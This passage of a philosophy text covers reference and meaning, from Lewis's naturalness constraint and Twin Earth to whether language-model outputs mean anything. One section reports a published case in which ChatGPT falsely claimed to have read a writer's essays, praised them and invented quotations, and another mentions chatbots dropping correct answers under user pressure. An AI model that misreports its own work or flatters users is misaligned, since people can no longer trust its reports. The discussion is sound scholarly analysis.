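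On the permuted interpretation, "is soft" applies to anything that stands in for a soft thing. To define that property, we have to define softness first and then list the stand-ins, and the list for a whole universe would be very long. The ordinary interpretation doesn't need the list and is more natural.

By balancing naturalness against truth, Lewis gives an interpreter a reason to find a speaker wrong, which charity alone does not provide. If someone says that whales are fish, we could make him right by taking "fish" to cover whales, but fish without whales may be a natural enough group that it is better to treat him as mistaken.

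Naturalness is much less useful for the choices interpreters usually face. Ketches are about as natural a kind of boat as yawls, and noon is as natural a time for a meal as evening. Lewis thought that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts were only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. His constraint rules out interpretations that nobody would seriously propose, but an interpreter still has to look at the boat to interpret the companion's remark about the yawl.

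Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in such classes, since physicists claim to discover which properties matter most. The reply is fair for mass and charge, but it doesn't explain why the word "cat", used by someone who knows no physics, should refer to something that can be defined briefly in the terms of physics.

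Williams develops a more technical objection. An interpretation built by permutation is always more complicated to define than the ordinary one, because its definition starts from the ordinary one. But the logician Leon Henkin showed how to construct an interpretation for any consistent set of sentences directly from the sentences, much as an interpreter could fit twenty names and twenty predicates to any pattern of answers. The objects in such an interpretation can be numbers. If defining cats in terms of fundamental physics takes a very long definition, the interpretation that uses numbers might be shorter to define, and "Tibbles" would then refer to a number. Lewis could exclude numbers because they cause nothing, but then his account would depend on causation after all.

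### Williams's better reasoner

Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) gives a reason natural properties should matter. He holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she responds best to reasons, given her evidence and what she is disposed to do. This is a form of interpretationism with a stricter standard than consistency.

Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, applies it to a thinker called Sally, who has watched many balls move and concludes that all red balls turn upwards. On the ordinary interpretation, she has explained what she saw by a simple law about redness. On a permuted interpretation, her law is about being the stand-in for something red. The two laws hold in the same situations, but the second is a terrible explanation of how balls move, and anyone who accepted it on this evidence would be reasoning badly. The permuted interpretation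 is therefore wrong, because it implies that Sally is a worse thinker.

The argument depends on some properties being better suited to explanation than others, so it needs something like Lewis's ranking. It adds a connection between the ranking and the thinker. Natural properties are better candidates for what Sally means because good reasoners use them to explain things.

The philosopher Imogen Dickie objected with a case in which a demon hits balls about on a whim, and the red ones Sally sees happen to go upwards. Neither redness nor its permuted counterpart explains how the balls move. Yet Sally is following a ball with her eyes, and is surely thinking about that ball.

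Williams replied that Sally has reasoned well from misleading evidence. A good explanation, in the sense he needs, must be simple, predict the data and use the right kind of property, but it needn't be true. He conceded that this reply works only if redness is still the right kind of property in a world where it explains nothing. He defended that by saying that a method of reasoning should be judged by how well it does in normal worlds, and that a world is normal only if every property of the right kind explains something in it. By that definition the demon's world isn't normal, which protects his account, but Dickie has little reason to accept the definition unless she already agrees with him about Sally.

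As a shortcut, Chalmers suggested letting perception settle what Sally's words for spatial relations refer to. A perceptual state might represent one thing as being on another because its function is to be produced by such events. Williams thinks the permutation problem arises again here, because in the world of three objects, something is on something else exactly when some pair of objects stands in the permuted relation. If the state has the function of being produced when one thing is on another, it also has the function of being produced when some pair stands in the permuted relation.

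To separate the two states of affairs, we have to say that the cat's being on the mat causes Sally's perception and that the cherry's standing in the permuted relation to the cat does not, even though neither can happen without the other. Most people would readily say this, especially if the cherry is far away. Williams wanted an account of representation that didn't start from such a fine distinction, but anyone willing to start from it can make more use of causes than he does.

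Williams also discusses interpretations that change the truth conditions of whole thoughts. In one example, a bubble around Sally includes everything she will ever perceive or affect. An interpreter can assign her a relation that coincides with "is on" inside the bubble and is something else outside it. This interpretation fits everything she does, but it gives a different content to her thought that a cat is on a mat in a distant galaxy. Such "bubble" interpretations are harder to dismiss as a quarrel about words. The bubble can be as large as we like, and could include the surroundings of all her ancestors, so no observation of Sally will rule these interpretations out. He rejects them because they make her opinions about distant places unreasonable, even when those opinions are consistent.

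### Positions in a space of similarities

The arguments so far have been about how words connect with things. Paul Churchland suggested instead comparing two thinkers' concepts by where each concept sits among that thinker's other concepts. A network of neurons responds to each thing it encounters with a pattern of activity, which can be treated as a position in a space with one dimension for each neuron. The network might place cats near dogs and both far from cars. Churchland proposed that a concept's position in such a space determines its content, and that two thinkers have similar concepts if the positions are similar.

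This would help with holism. If the content of one belief depends on its links to all the others, no two people ever believe exactly the same thing, but their beliefs might still be similar.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If one network's first dimension registers how large an animal is and another's registers how dangerous it is, a score of 0.8 on both is no evidence about whether their concepts are alike. To say that the dimensions are the same, we have to say what each one represents, which is what Churchland had set out to explain.

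Churchland later answered by comparing the distances between positions instead of the positions themselves. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had trained small networks to classify colours from differently coded measurements of light. They calculated the distances between each network's responses to the same set of colours, then checked whether these distances correlated across networks.

With three concepts, the comparison looks like this.

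| Pair | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2 | 4 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 10 |
| Cat and car | 6 | 12 |

Each distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the two triangles have the same shape, whatever the dimensions of each network represent. This answers the objection as Fodor and Lepore first stated it.

But the table uses the same labels for both networks. Laakso and Cottrell could label the responses because they knew which colour had produced each one, so their comparison relied on shared stimuli. If B's three positions had no labels, we could restore them from the shape alone, because the three distances are all different and only one pairing preserves their proportions. If the distance from cat to car were 5 in A and 10 in B, however, cat and dog could trade places without changing the shape, and we could not tell which of the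 two was which. Less symmetrical shapes can be matched in fewer ways.

### Translating between text models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried matching unlabelled positions on a large scale. A text embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model produces for a passage of text, and similar passages get similar lists. Different models give the same passage very different lists. Jha and colleagues wanted to convert one model's lists into another's without using any passage that both models had processed.

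Their system, vec2vec, converts the lists from both models into a common form and then into the form used by either model. They trained it on two non-overlapping sets of a million short text sequences, drawn from questions and Wikipedia passages. The training pushed it to satisfy four conditions.

1. A separate network, trained to spot converted lists, should be unable to distinguish them from genuine ones.
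2. A list that goes into the common form and back into its own should come out unchanged.
3. So should a list that goes over to the other model's form and back again.
4. Converted lists should be related to each other in the same way as the originals.

Jha and colleagues tested a conversion by comparing the converted embedding with the second model's own embeddings of 8,192 passages and checking whether the closest one was for the same passage. They ran this test in both directions between every pair of five models, 20 in all.

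Six of the directions are weak evidence because they connect three models built on the same earlier network. Even without conversion, their lists for the same passage were the closest match at least 99% of the time. In the other 14 directions, the unconverted lists almost never matched, while the converted ones matched between 82% and 100% of the time. The average cosine similarity between a converted list and its target, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was between 0.74 and 0.87. A rival method, which was given all 8,192 candidates in advance and searched for the best overall pairing, also found almost no correct matches in these directions.

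Performance was worse on text unlike the training text. On hospital records, conversion from a model called Granite to one called GTR found the right match 60% of the time, but conversion from GTR to one called E5 found it only 1% of the time. The cosine similarity in the second case was still 0.82, so a converted list can be close to its target but even closer to many others. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

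The successes are still striking, since nothing in the training paired one model's lists with the other's. They also worried the researchers, because someone who steals a database containing only embeddings from an unknown model could convert them and learn, for example, what an email was about. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses much simpler linear transformations for the same task.

Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with the same aim on the same kind of data develop a shared "universal" structure, even when their designs and training texts differ. The main tests of this conjecture used English text from one collection, so any structure the networks share could come from the world, from English, or from the habits of people who write on the internet.

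### Three groups of listeners

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared different languages using existing brain scans of 49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and 29 French speakers. Each person had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 100 minutes. The researchers also ran each version of the text through a language model trained only on that language.

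They first compared the models with each other. A rotation turns a whole space without changing any distances in it. They used half of the roughly 1,650 sentences to find the rotation that best lined up each pair of models, then tested it on the other half. On average, the correlation between lined-up sentences was 0.115 higher than in untrained models. This difference rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last.

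These correlations are weak, but they are for sentences that were not used to fit the rotation, in models that were not trained on each other's language. The English and French models were more alike than either was to the Chinese model, so some of the similarity probably comes from related languages or cultures rather than from a shared world.

Next, Zada and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each listener's brain activity from the language model's internal representation of the story. They trained it on eight of the nine parts of the recording and tested it on the ninth. A model trained on an English speaker also worked for people listening in French or Chinese, though slightly less well. The predictions worked in almost the same brain regions within a language as across languages, and the maps of those regions had a correlation of 0.974. That figure describes where the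 predictions succeeded, not how accurate they were. Accuracy fell most in areas that process the sounds of speech, as one would expect if the rest reflected meaning.

In a further test, the researchers used one model trained on about 100 languages and replaced the English text with translations. The closer a language's embeddings were to the English ones, the better they predicted English speakers' brain activity, with a correlation of 0.87. For French speakers, the correlation was 0.79.

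Unlike Jha and colleagues, Zada and colleagues always knew which sentences corresponded, because human translators had matched them. We can therefore learn from their study how people and models represent sentences that we have independent reason to think mean the same. They could not have used it to discover that the French and Chinese listeners were hearing the same story.

### A dictionary without a world

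Suppose vec2vec converts model A's list for "The cat is on the mat" into model B's list for the same sentence. An engineer then has, in effect, a dictionary between the two models, and can use A's tools on B's data. The dictionary can also expose differences in usage that someone comparing only the spelling would miss. If B had learned English only from northerners who call lunch "dinner", its list for "Anna is coming to dinner" might lie close to its lists for sentences about midday, and a good conversion would pair it with A's list for "Anna is coming to lunch".

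The permutation argument concerns what words refer to, which the dictionary doesn't establish. Suppose A's "cat" refers to cats, while B's words refer to things through the permutation f, so that B's "cat" refers to cherries. Nothing in B changes, including its lists and the distances between them, and the conversion from A succeeds exactly as often. The dictionary is equally good if both models refer to cats, if both refer to cherries, or if neither refers to anything.

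Churchland could reply that we should compare the whole space with the world. The distances between a network's positions for colours might mirror the similarities between the colours themselves, as the distances on a street map of Bath mirror those in Bath but not those in York.

Putnam's argument is an obstacle here. Lewis traces it back to the mathematician Max Newman, who in 1928 criticized Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can be given any structure if we are free to choose the relations between them. For example, York has enough street corners to match the map of Bath if "next to" can stand for an arbitrary list of pairs. The map picks out Bath only if "next to" has to mean a natural relation, such as being a short walk away. Lewis's constraint helps because a lopsided structure may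 fit only one set of things when its relations must be natural.

Even a perfect natural fit might be an accident. Putnam's book opens with an ant whose path in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no other connection with him that would explain the likeness. Putnam concluded that such a likeness is not enough to make the line represent Churchill. It isn't necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents him and looks nothing like him.

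Language models differ from the ant because they learned from the sentences of people who had seen cats. If two models' spaces have the same shape because both learned from such people, someone who already knows what A's "cat" refers to has good reason to expect B's to refer to the same thing. That reason depends on where the models got their words, which the engineer with the dictionary has to find out separately.

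## Water on two planets and a chatbot's sentence about Madrid

According to two thought experiments from the 1970s, where a word comes from affects what it means for people as well as for text models. In each, two speakers match in all they say and all that happens inside them, yet their words differ in content because they live in different places or among different people. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on such surroundings.

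### Two kinds of water

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours where people speak what sounds like English. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but instead of H2O it is a compound with a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the liquids apart, an Earthman called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in looks, feelings and inner monologue.

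Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and that his double's refers to XYZ. His explanation starts with how people teach the word. Someone points at a glass and says "This is water", and the word then covers whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around the speaker call "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on what they are made of, which chemists may take centuries to discover. If Oscar said "That's water" about a bottle of XYZ from Twin Earth, he would be wrong, but his double would be right to say it about the same bottle.

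Philosophers had usually assumed that knowing what a word means is being in a certain inner state, and that a word's meaning determines what it refers to. The two men are in the same inner state but refer to different liquids, so the assumptions can't both be true. Putnam gave up the first and concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

A critic can reply that in 1750 "water" covered both liquids, as "jade" covers two different minerals. Putnam's verdict depends on our agreeing that the chemists discovered what the word had always referred to, instead of deciding to use it more narrowly. The set-up also supposes that Oscar and his double match molecule for molecule, which they can't, because a human body is mostly water.

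### A patient's thigh

Tyler Burge's case, from "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), avoids that problem and concerns beliefs directly. A patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, including that it makes his wrists ache and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient is surprised but accepts this, and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

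Burge then keeps the patient's body, sensations and whole physical history the same and changes only how other people use the word. In this imagined community, "arthritis", as doctors use it and dictionaries define it, also covers certain ailments outside the joints, including the one in the patient's thigh. When the patient says that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, he is right. Burge concludes that the patient in the second story has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody around him has a word for it.

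The patient resembles the companion who learned "yawl" from a wrongly captioned picture but means to use it as sailors do. The doctor's explanation changes the patient's mind about his leg. It should not do so if, as an interpreter could instead say, he has a private notion that covers thighs and he and the doctor are talking about different ailments. Burge argued that the patient was worried about his thigh, not just wrong about a word, and that we ordinarily report worries like his with the word "arthritis" even when the person only half understands it.

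### What an interpreter with only the outputs would miss

However many questions an interpreter asked Oscar and his double in 1750, they would give the same answers with the same firmness. In the formula h(s) = b(c(s)), h is the same for both men, but the content assignments c differ, and so do the contents in which b records their confidence. To find the difference, she would have to examine the liquid in their rivers, because examining their brains wouldn't reveal it.

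Both interpretations of "water" are natural, and which one is correct depends on an ordinary fact about the local liquid. So on Putnam's view there is a right answer about what Oscar means, even though his outputs alone don't determine it. In the permutation argument, by contrast, the rival interpretation was contrived, and it was unclear what could count against it.

An interpreter from Earth would correctly translate Oscar's "water" as her own "water". They drink from the same rivers, so the two words refer to the same liquid whether or not she knows any chemistry. She would translate his double's "water" the same way, with equal confidence, but she would be wrong because the double's word refers to a different liquid. Her success with Oscar comes from their shared surroundings, which a transcript doesn't record.

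### Narrow content

Oscar and his double still seem to share something, since both reach for a glass when thirsty and it would be odd if the explanation differed between their planets. Some philosophers therefore say that a thought has two kinds of content. Its broad content depends on the thinker's surroundings and gives its truth conditions, while its narrow content is shared by exact doubles.

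Jerry Fodor proposed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that narrow content is a rule that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives a broad content.

| What both doubles say | Broad content in the first setting | Broad content in the second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "That's water" | On Earth: that it is H2O | On Twin Earth: that it is XYZ |
| "I have arthritis in my thigh" | Among us: that he has a joint disease in his thigh | In Burge's other community: that he has one of a wider group of ailments there |

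The word "I" works in a similar way. When Ruth and Anna each say "I'm hungry", they follow the same rule but say different things, one about Ruth and the other about Anna.

The rule has no truth value until we specify the surroundings, so narrow content has no truth conditions of its own. An interpreter who knew it could predict that both of Burge's patients will make an appointment, but not which of them the doctor will need to correct. Narrow content is also hard to put into words. We might try "the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers around here", but Oscar could think about water without thinking about rivers. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, so any description he had in mind would fit both trees, yet he didn't think that elms were beeches. We could add "the tree that experts call an elm", but then the thought is partly about a word. Fodor himself later decided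 that psychology could do without narrow content.

### Externalism without the human conditions

Suppose someone asks Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Claude has never been to Madrid or seen a picture of it. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't connect words with things. The obvious externalist reply is that people can talk about Shakespeare without having met him.

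Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, developed the reply for AI systems in general. They compare two programs. One divides 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008, finds no exact divisor and prints "5009 is a prime number". We can read the code to see why its output means that 5009 is prime. The other is a neural network that gives a loan applicant a credit score of 550. Nothing in its arithmetic is recognizably about credit, and with different training data the same program could have learned to guess people's politics. Its engineers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Cappelen and Dever think we should look to that history, rather than to the program's arithmetic, to find out what 550 means.

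Cappelen and Dever also think philosophers have built human peculiarities into externalism. One theory says that we see snakes as snakes because our ancestors survived by spotting them, but a program has no ancestors. Another, which Kripke held, says that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Cappelen and Dever want to remove conditions that apply only to people, but removing everything specific would leave only the empty claim that content has something to do with the world.

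Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to decide how much to remove. In his example, a man who believes he can read character from faces looks at Bea and says that she has three virtues. She has none of them, but a stranger in New Zealand has all three. As in Grandy's martini example, making the man right would mean taking him to be talking about the stranger. Williamson would instead choose the interpretation that gives the man the most knowledge. That favours Bea, because he can know by looking that she is in front of him. For machines, Cappelen and Dever would choose the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to us, the interpreters. For example, if we take "Madrid" in Claude's output to refer to Madrid, we learn a fact about Spain.

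This standard seems too generous. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a frog that evolved to make a noise like the English word "rain" only on nights before rain. We could learn tomorrow's weather from the noise, but it isn't an English word. An output may be worth attention because we can learn from it, but that doesn't show that it has linguistic meaning.

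*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) argues in the other direction. Cappelen and Dever now start from the observation that ChatGPT told them that Paris is the capital of France, and conclude that it can talk about Paris. They require any good theory of reference to allow for this, whereas they previously looked for a theory first and then asked whether ChatGPT satisfied it. They point out that we treat people in the same way, since nobody waits for philosophers to agree on a theory of reference before accepting that Parisians can talk about Paris.

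The comparison is less helpful than it looks because the debate is about whether ChatGPT refers to Paris, and nobody in it doubts that Parisians do. The observation supports the view that ChatGPT refers to Paris only if there is no other good explanation of why its output seems to be about Paris, and opponents offer one.

### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words refer because of where the model got them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, illustrate the argument with Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false, but her claim is still about Peano because she got the name from people who use it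 for him. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that language models are in Lucy's position, and that learning from text in which people have already used words to refer to things is enough for the models' words to refer too.

Kripke would add that Lucy must intend to use the name as others do. If she decides to call her pet aardvark "Napoleon", her use of the name no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that most speakers couldn't state such an intention, so it must be minimal, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a community of speakers. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have even this intention, but they see none that models can't.

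Lederman and Mahowald ask how much meaning a machine could pass on without having any beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the copier, because its words come from an author who was writing about him. A program that picks single words at random from a library also copies meaningful words. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the whole sentence meaningless, because the words were combined only by chance.

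Suppose a program replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that somebody did write. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar on a larger scale. The models produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. On this account, Claude's sentence about Madrid is meaningful for much the same reason that a photocopy is, even if nobody had written that exact sentence before.

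The account has difficulty explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the orders of the revolution's later leaders. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. In a harder version, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names the parts. Nobody could have named these parts earlier, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

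Lederman and Mahowald look for a human intention that could give such names their reference, and they find a problem with each candidate.

- People rate a model's answers during training, but models that have not had this training seem able to do the task too.
- The developers might intend the model's words to refer. But one team could build a network to measure how probable sentences are, and another could build the same network as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
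- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a random process could have produced the prompt.
- The reader might supply the reference, but a reader can do as much for marks that the wind leaves in sand.

If the model has intentions, as an interpretationist might say, it can introduce a name as people do. Lederman and Mahowald count the new names as some evidence that models have attitudes. They also have some sympathy with the alternative view that a model's old words refer but its new names don't.

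### The case for no meaning at all

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output about Madrid means anything. They argue that a sentence has meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners could interpret her as saying something true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to call her sentence false, because she meant the animal. They say the same about pronouns and words like "tall". More generally, they argue that any string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect it with one of them.

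For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". She doesn't have to think about her intentions. They doubt that anything similar happens in a language model. The model receives text as numbered fragments that often don't match whole words, and it learns to predict the next number. Networks of the same design also work on proteins and brain scans, and they think such a network cannot register that its numbers stand for language.

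We nevertheless learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by comparing a chatbot's output to a trail left by Putnam's ant that happens to spell an English sentence. On their account, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence and choose the interpretation likely to teach us most. If we ask for a flying mammal and the output contains "bat", we think of the animal. They call the result "ersatz meaning". This lets them explain why ChatGPT seems to talk about Paris without granting that it does. But a chatbot answers most questions about capitals correctly, while the ant's sentence would be an accident. The pretence explains how we use the answers, but we need a further account of why they are so often true.

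Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case rests on the claim that a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true when the word enters the network, but the network then adjusts the list to fit the surrounding words, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. In training, words such as "tennis" and "serve" push the list for one sense of "racket" in one direction, and words such as "din" and "banging" push the list for the other sense elsewhere. Stone and Stojnić cite studies of earlier models that found separate representations for a word's different senses. If one of these representations leads a model to output "bat", the model has something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They could answer that the representation isn't about animals, but they would then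 be relying on the dispute over externalism and could no longer appeal to ambiguity.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language called English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with exactly the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would have the same weights and give the same outputs. They take this to refute Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

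But the example has the same structure as Twin Earth, with different training text in place of different water. The people who wrote the English* text understand it, so it still has a meaning, though not the one it has in English. An externalist will say that the two models are doubles whose words differ in content, just as Oscar's word "water" differs in content from his double's. The example does show that nobody could work out the meanings from the weights alone. To conclude that the outputs are meaningless, we would also have to assume that meaning must come from inside the system.

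### English words whoever produces them

Stone and Stojnić think the dispute comes from holding three claims that can't all be true: that chatbots produce meaningful language, that language is meaningful only if whoever produces it intends to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the claim that the language is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in their 2025 book, give up the claim that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić give up the requirement of intentions, for people as well as chatbots.

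One argument against tying meaning to intention relies on slips of the tongue. A trivia contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because what she said is false, even if everyone can tell what happened. She never intended to use the word "rats", so her intention can't be what gave it its meaning. If meaning depended on intention, her sentence should be either true or meaningless, and neither seems right.

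On their own account, it matters which word the speaker retrieved from their mental dictionary. Psychologists describe a network of stored words in which thinking of a dog activates "dog" but also, more weakly, "cat" and "bone". Speakers usually retrieve the right word, but sometimes they retrieve a related one. A sound counts as a particular English word, with that word's ordinary meaning, if the stored item that produced it goes back, through other speakers, to the word's origin. This also explains why Sita was wrong about the window, since she selected the word for the animal.

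Stone and Stojnić argue that language models acquire stored words in a comparable way, from text that people wrote, and select from them when producing output. Wind and waves don't select words, so the marks they leave in sand are meaningless. A model doesn't need to take part in the conventions of English, just as a chess program doesn't need to care about the rules of chess for us to interpret its outputs as moves.

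They apply the same approach to "Marion Starlight". Suppose a friend plays the naming game and means to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but gets the history wrong and describes Robespierre. They think her text is about Robespierre, whatever she had in mind. This resembles Wilson's rule of choosing whoever makes the most statements true, but Kripke's objection doesn't apply, because a new name has no chain of earlier speakers to follow. Readers may disagree, though. If the friend said afterwards that she had meant Barras, many people would conclude that she had told them false things about him.

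### What the sentence means and what the system believes

Stone and Stojnić treat the claim that a chatbot's output is meaningful as a weak one. They imagine three chatbots that would produce exactly the same conversation. One is run by a crowd of very fast human workers, another stitches together passages from a library by simple rules, and the third is a neural network. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means the same thing from all three. The workers believe it but the stitching program believes nothing, so an interpreter can't tell from the sentence's meaning whether anything behind it believes it.

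To infer a belief from the sentence, an interpreter has to establish that the system accepts the sentence and isn't merely producing it, which is Lewis's problem of getting from an output to h. She also has to establish that the state in which it accepts the sentence has the same content as the English words. The quiz contestant shows that the two contents can differ, because the public content of her sentence is that rats are Felidae, but she believes something about cats.

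Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept all this and keep much of what they care about. If they said only that a chatbot doesn't mean anything by its sentence, Stone and Stojnić wouldn't disagree, because Stone and Stojnić leave open what the system itself means. The two sides would then disagree only about whether a sentence can mean something on an occasion when nobody means anything by it. The slip of the tongue suggests that a sentence can mean something its speaker doesn't, but the contestant was at least trying to say something.

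*Going Whole Hog* addresses both gaps with a short argument. Cappelen and Dever reason that ChatGPT understood the question, that understanding it requires knowing what the words mean, and that knowledge requires belief. The conclusion follows if ChatGPT understood the question. But the stitching program would give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show that ChatGPT understood.

Burge's patient complicates the distinction because his belief gets part of its content from the public meaning of "arthritis". He defers to doctors about the word, so his fear is about arthritis even though he misunderstands what arthritis is. If a chatbot defers to English speakers in the same way, its beliefs, if it has any, could get content from English too. Knowing what its sentences mean would then help an interpreter work out what it believes.

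The patient showed his deference by giving up his claim when the doctor corrected him. Chatbots also give up claims when corrected, but Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user objects. If the patient would have agreed just as readily with a doctor who said that arthritis affects only the hair, he was not deferring to the medical use of the word. An interpreter could test whether a model defers by offering it true and false corrections with equal confidence and seeing whether it accepts mainly the true ones. Even if it does, that might show only that the model has already stored the right definition.

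### "I am actually reading them"

Sentences a model produces about itself make the distinction harder to maintain, because their truth depends on the system that produced them. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It offered to pick the strongest, and when she asked how it would know, it replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. When she gave it a link to one, it called the essay "stunning".

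After a few more links, Guinzburg became suspicious and asked why the chatbot hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It replied that it was reading every word and praised a line about each, neither of which she had written. Eventually it said it could usually open essays on one website but had failed to open an essay on another. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the essays on the first site either.

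We can call these sentences false only if they mean something. Stone and Stojnić can use this point against critics who call chatbot output meaningless but also complain that it misleads people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the output is false under its ersatz meaning. But a company that advertised that its chatbot could read documents probably couldn't excuse false answers by telling a customer that they never meant anything.

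An interpreter guided by charity can't make the chatbot right by taking "read" to mean "process as numbers", because the chatbot had no text of the essays to process. The invented quotations also count against this interpretation. Engineers can check this sort of claim independently of the conversation by finding out whether the system ever opened the link.

It is harder to say what the system believed. It might have believed that it had read the essays, or represented that it hadn't and claimed that it had, or had no belief on the matter. The transcript fits all three. The system's later admission doesn't favour any of them, because it was also partly false and came when Guinzburg was plainly expecting one.

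"Stunning" raises a different problem, because calling a piece of writing stunning normally implies that you know the piece and are giving your own reaction. ChatGPT hadn't opened the essay, so its praise would have been unfounded even if it were capable of such reactions. Stone and Stojnić also doubt that any amount of computation of this kind produces genuine aesthetic judgments, though they don't argue for this at length and server logs couldn't settle it.

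### "I feel"

If a chatbot outputs "I feel sad", externalists have a reason to think "sad" means what it means when a human says it. Someone who has never had a migraine can ask what causes migraines, because she got the word from people who have them. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's "sad" refers to sadness. The sentence then means that the chatbot is sad, and it is false if the chatbot isn't.

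The word "I" fits this pattern less well. In a photocopied diary, "I feel cold" is still about the diarist, not the photocopier. If a model only passed on the reference of the words it had learned from, its "I" would refer to some human author or to nobody. Stone and Stojnić can avoid this problem because they think conventions settle what such words refer to in each new conversation. That still leaves the question of whether the "speaker" is the network, the program running the conversation or the character it presents to the user.

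In "The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief" (2003), Chalmers distinguishes the concept that speakers share when they use a word such as "red" from the concept someone can form by attending to what her own experience of red is like. On his view, the experience itself is part of the second concept. A physical double who had no experiences would say all the same things about red but would lack that concept. Similarly, a model's "I feel sad" might have its ordinary public meaning while the state behind it lacked the content of a sad person's thought. As with Oscar and his double, the outputs would be the same.

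Critics of the argument will deny that a double without experiences is possible, or that experience gives us concepts of this special kind. If they are right, the content of the model's state depends on its causes and on what it does, and an interpreter has more evidence about that content.

She still needs to know whether the sentence is true. A model trained on human writing will have seen "I feel sad" many times and could produce the words in a suitable place whether or not it felt anything. To get around this, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed in *Is Anyone Home?* (2017) to keep a system from learning what people say about consciousness and then see whether it came up with, or readily understood, ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving death.

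That would make the answers better evidence, but it would also remove the model's link to the history of the human words. If the isolated system invented a word that seemed to mean "feel", its developers would have to work out the meaning from scratch, like Quine's linguist. A system that learns "feel" from us gets the word's meaning along with thousands of examples of when people say it.

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Ethan Perez and Robert Long, 2023) suggests keeping the human words. Developers would train a model to answer questions about itself that they can check, and then ask it questions about experience that they can't. They would also check whether its answers stay consistent across contexts and between similar models. A model trained this way might learn not to claim that it has read an essay it never opened. Whether it would also become accurate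 about its feelings depends on whether it finds out about them the same way it finds out what it has read. It might instead go back to what people usually say about feelings.

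## Mrs T, and models that define a term but misapply it

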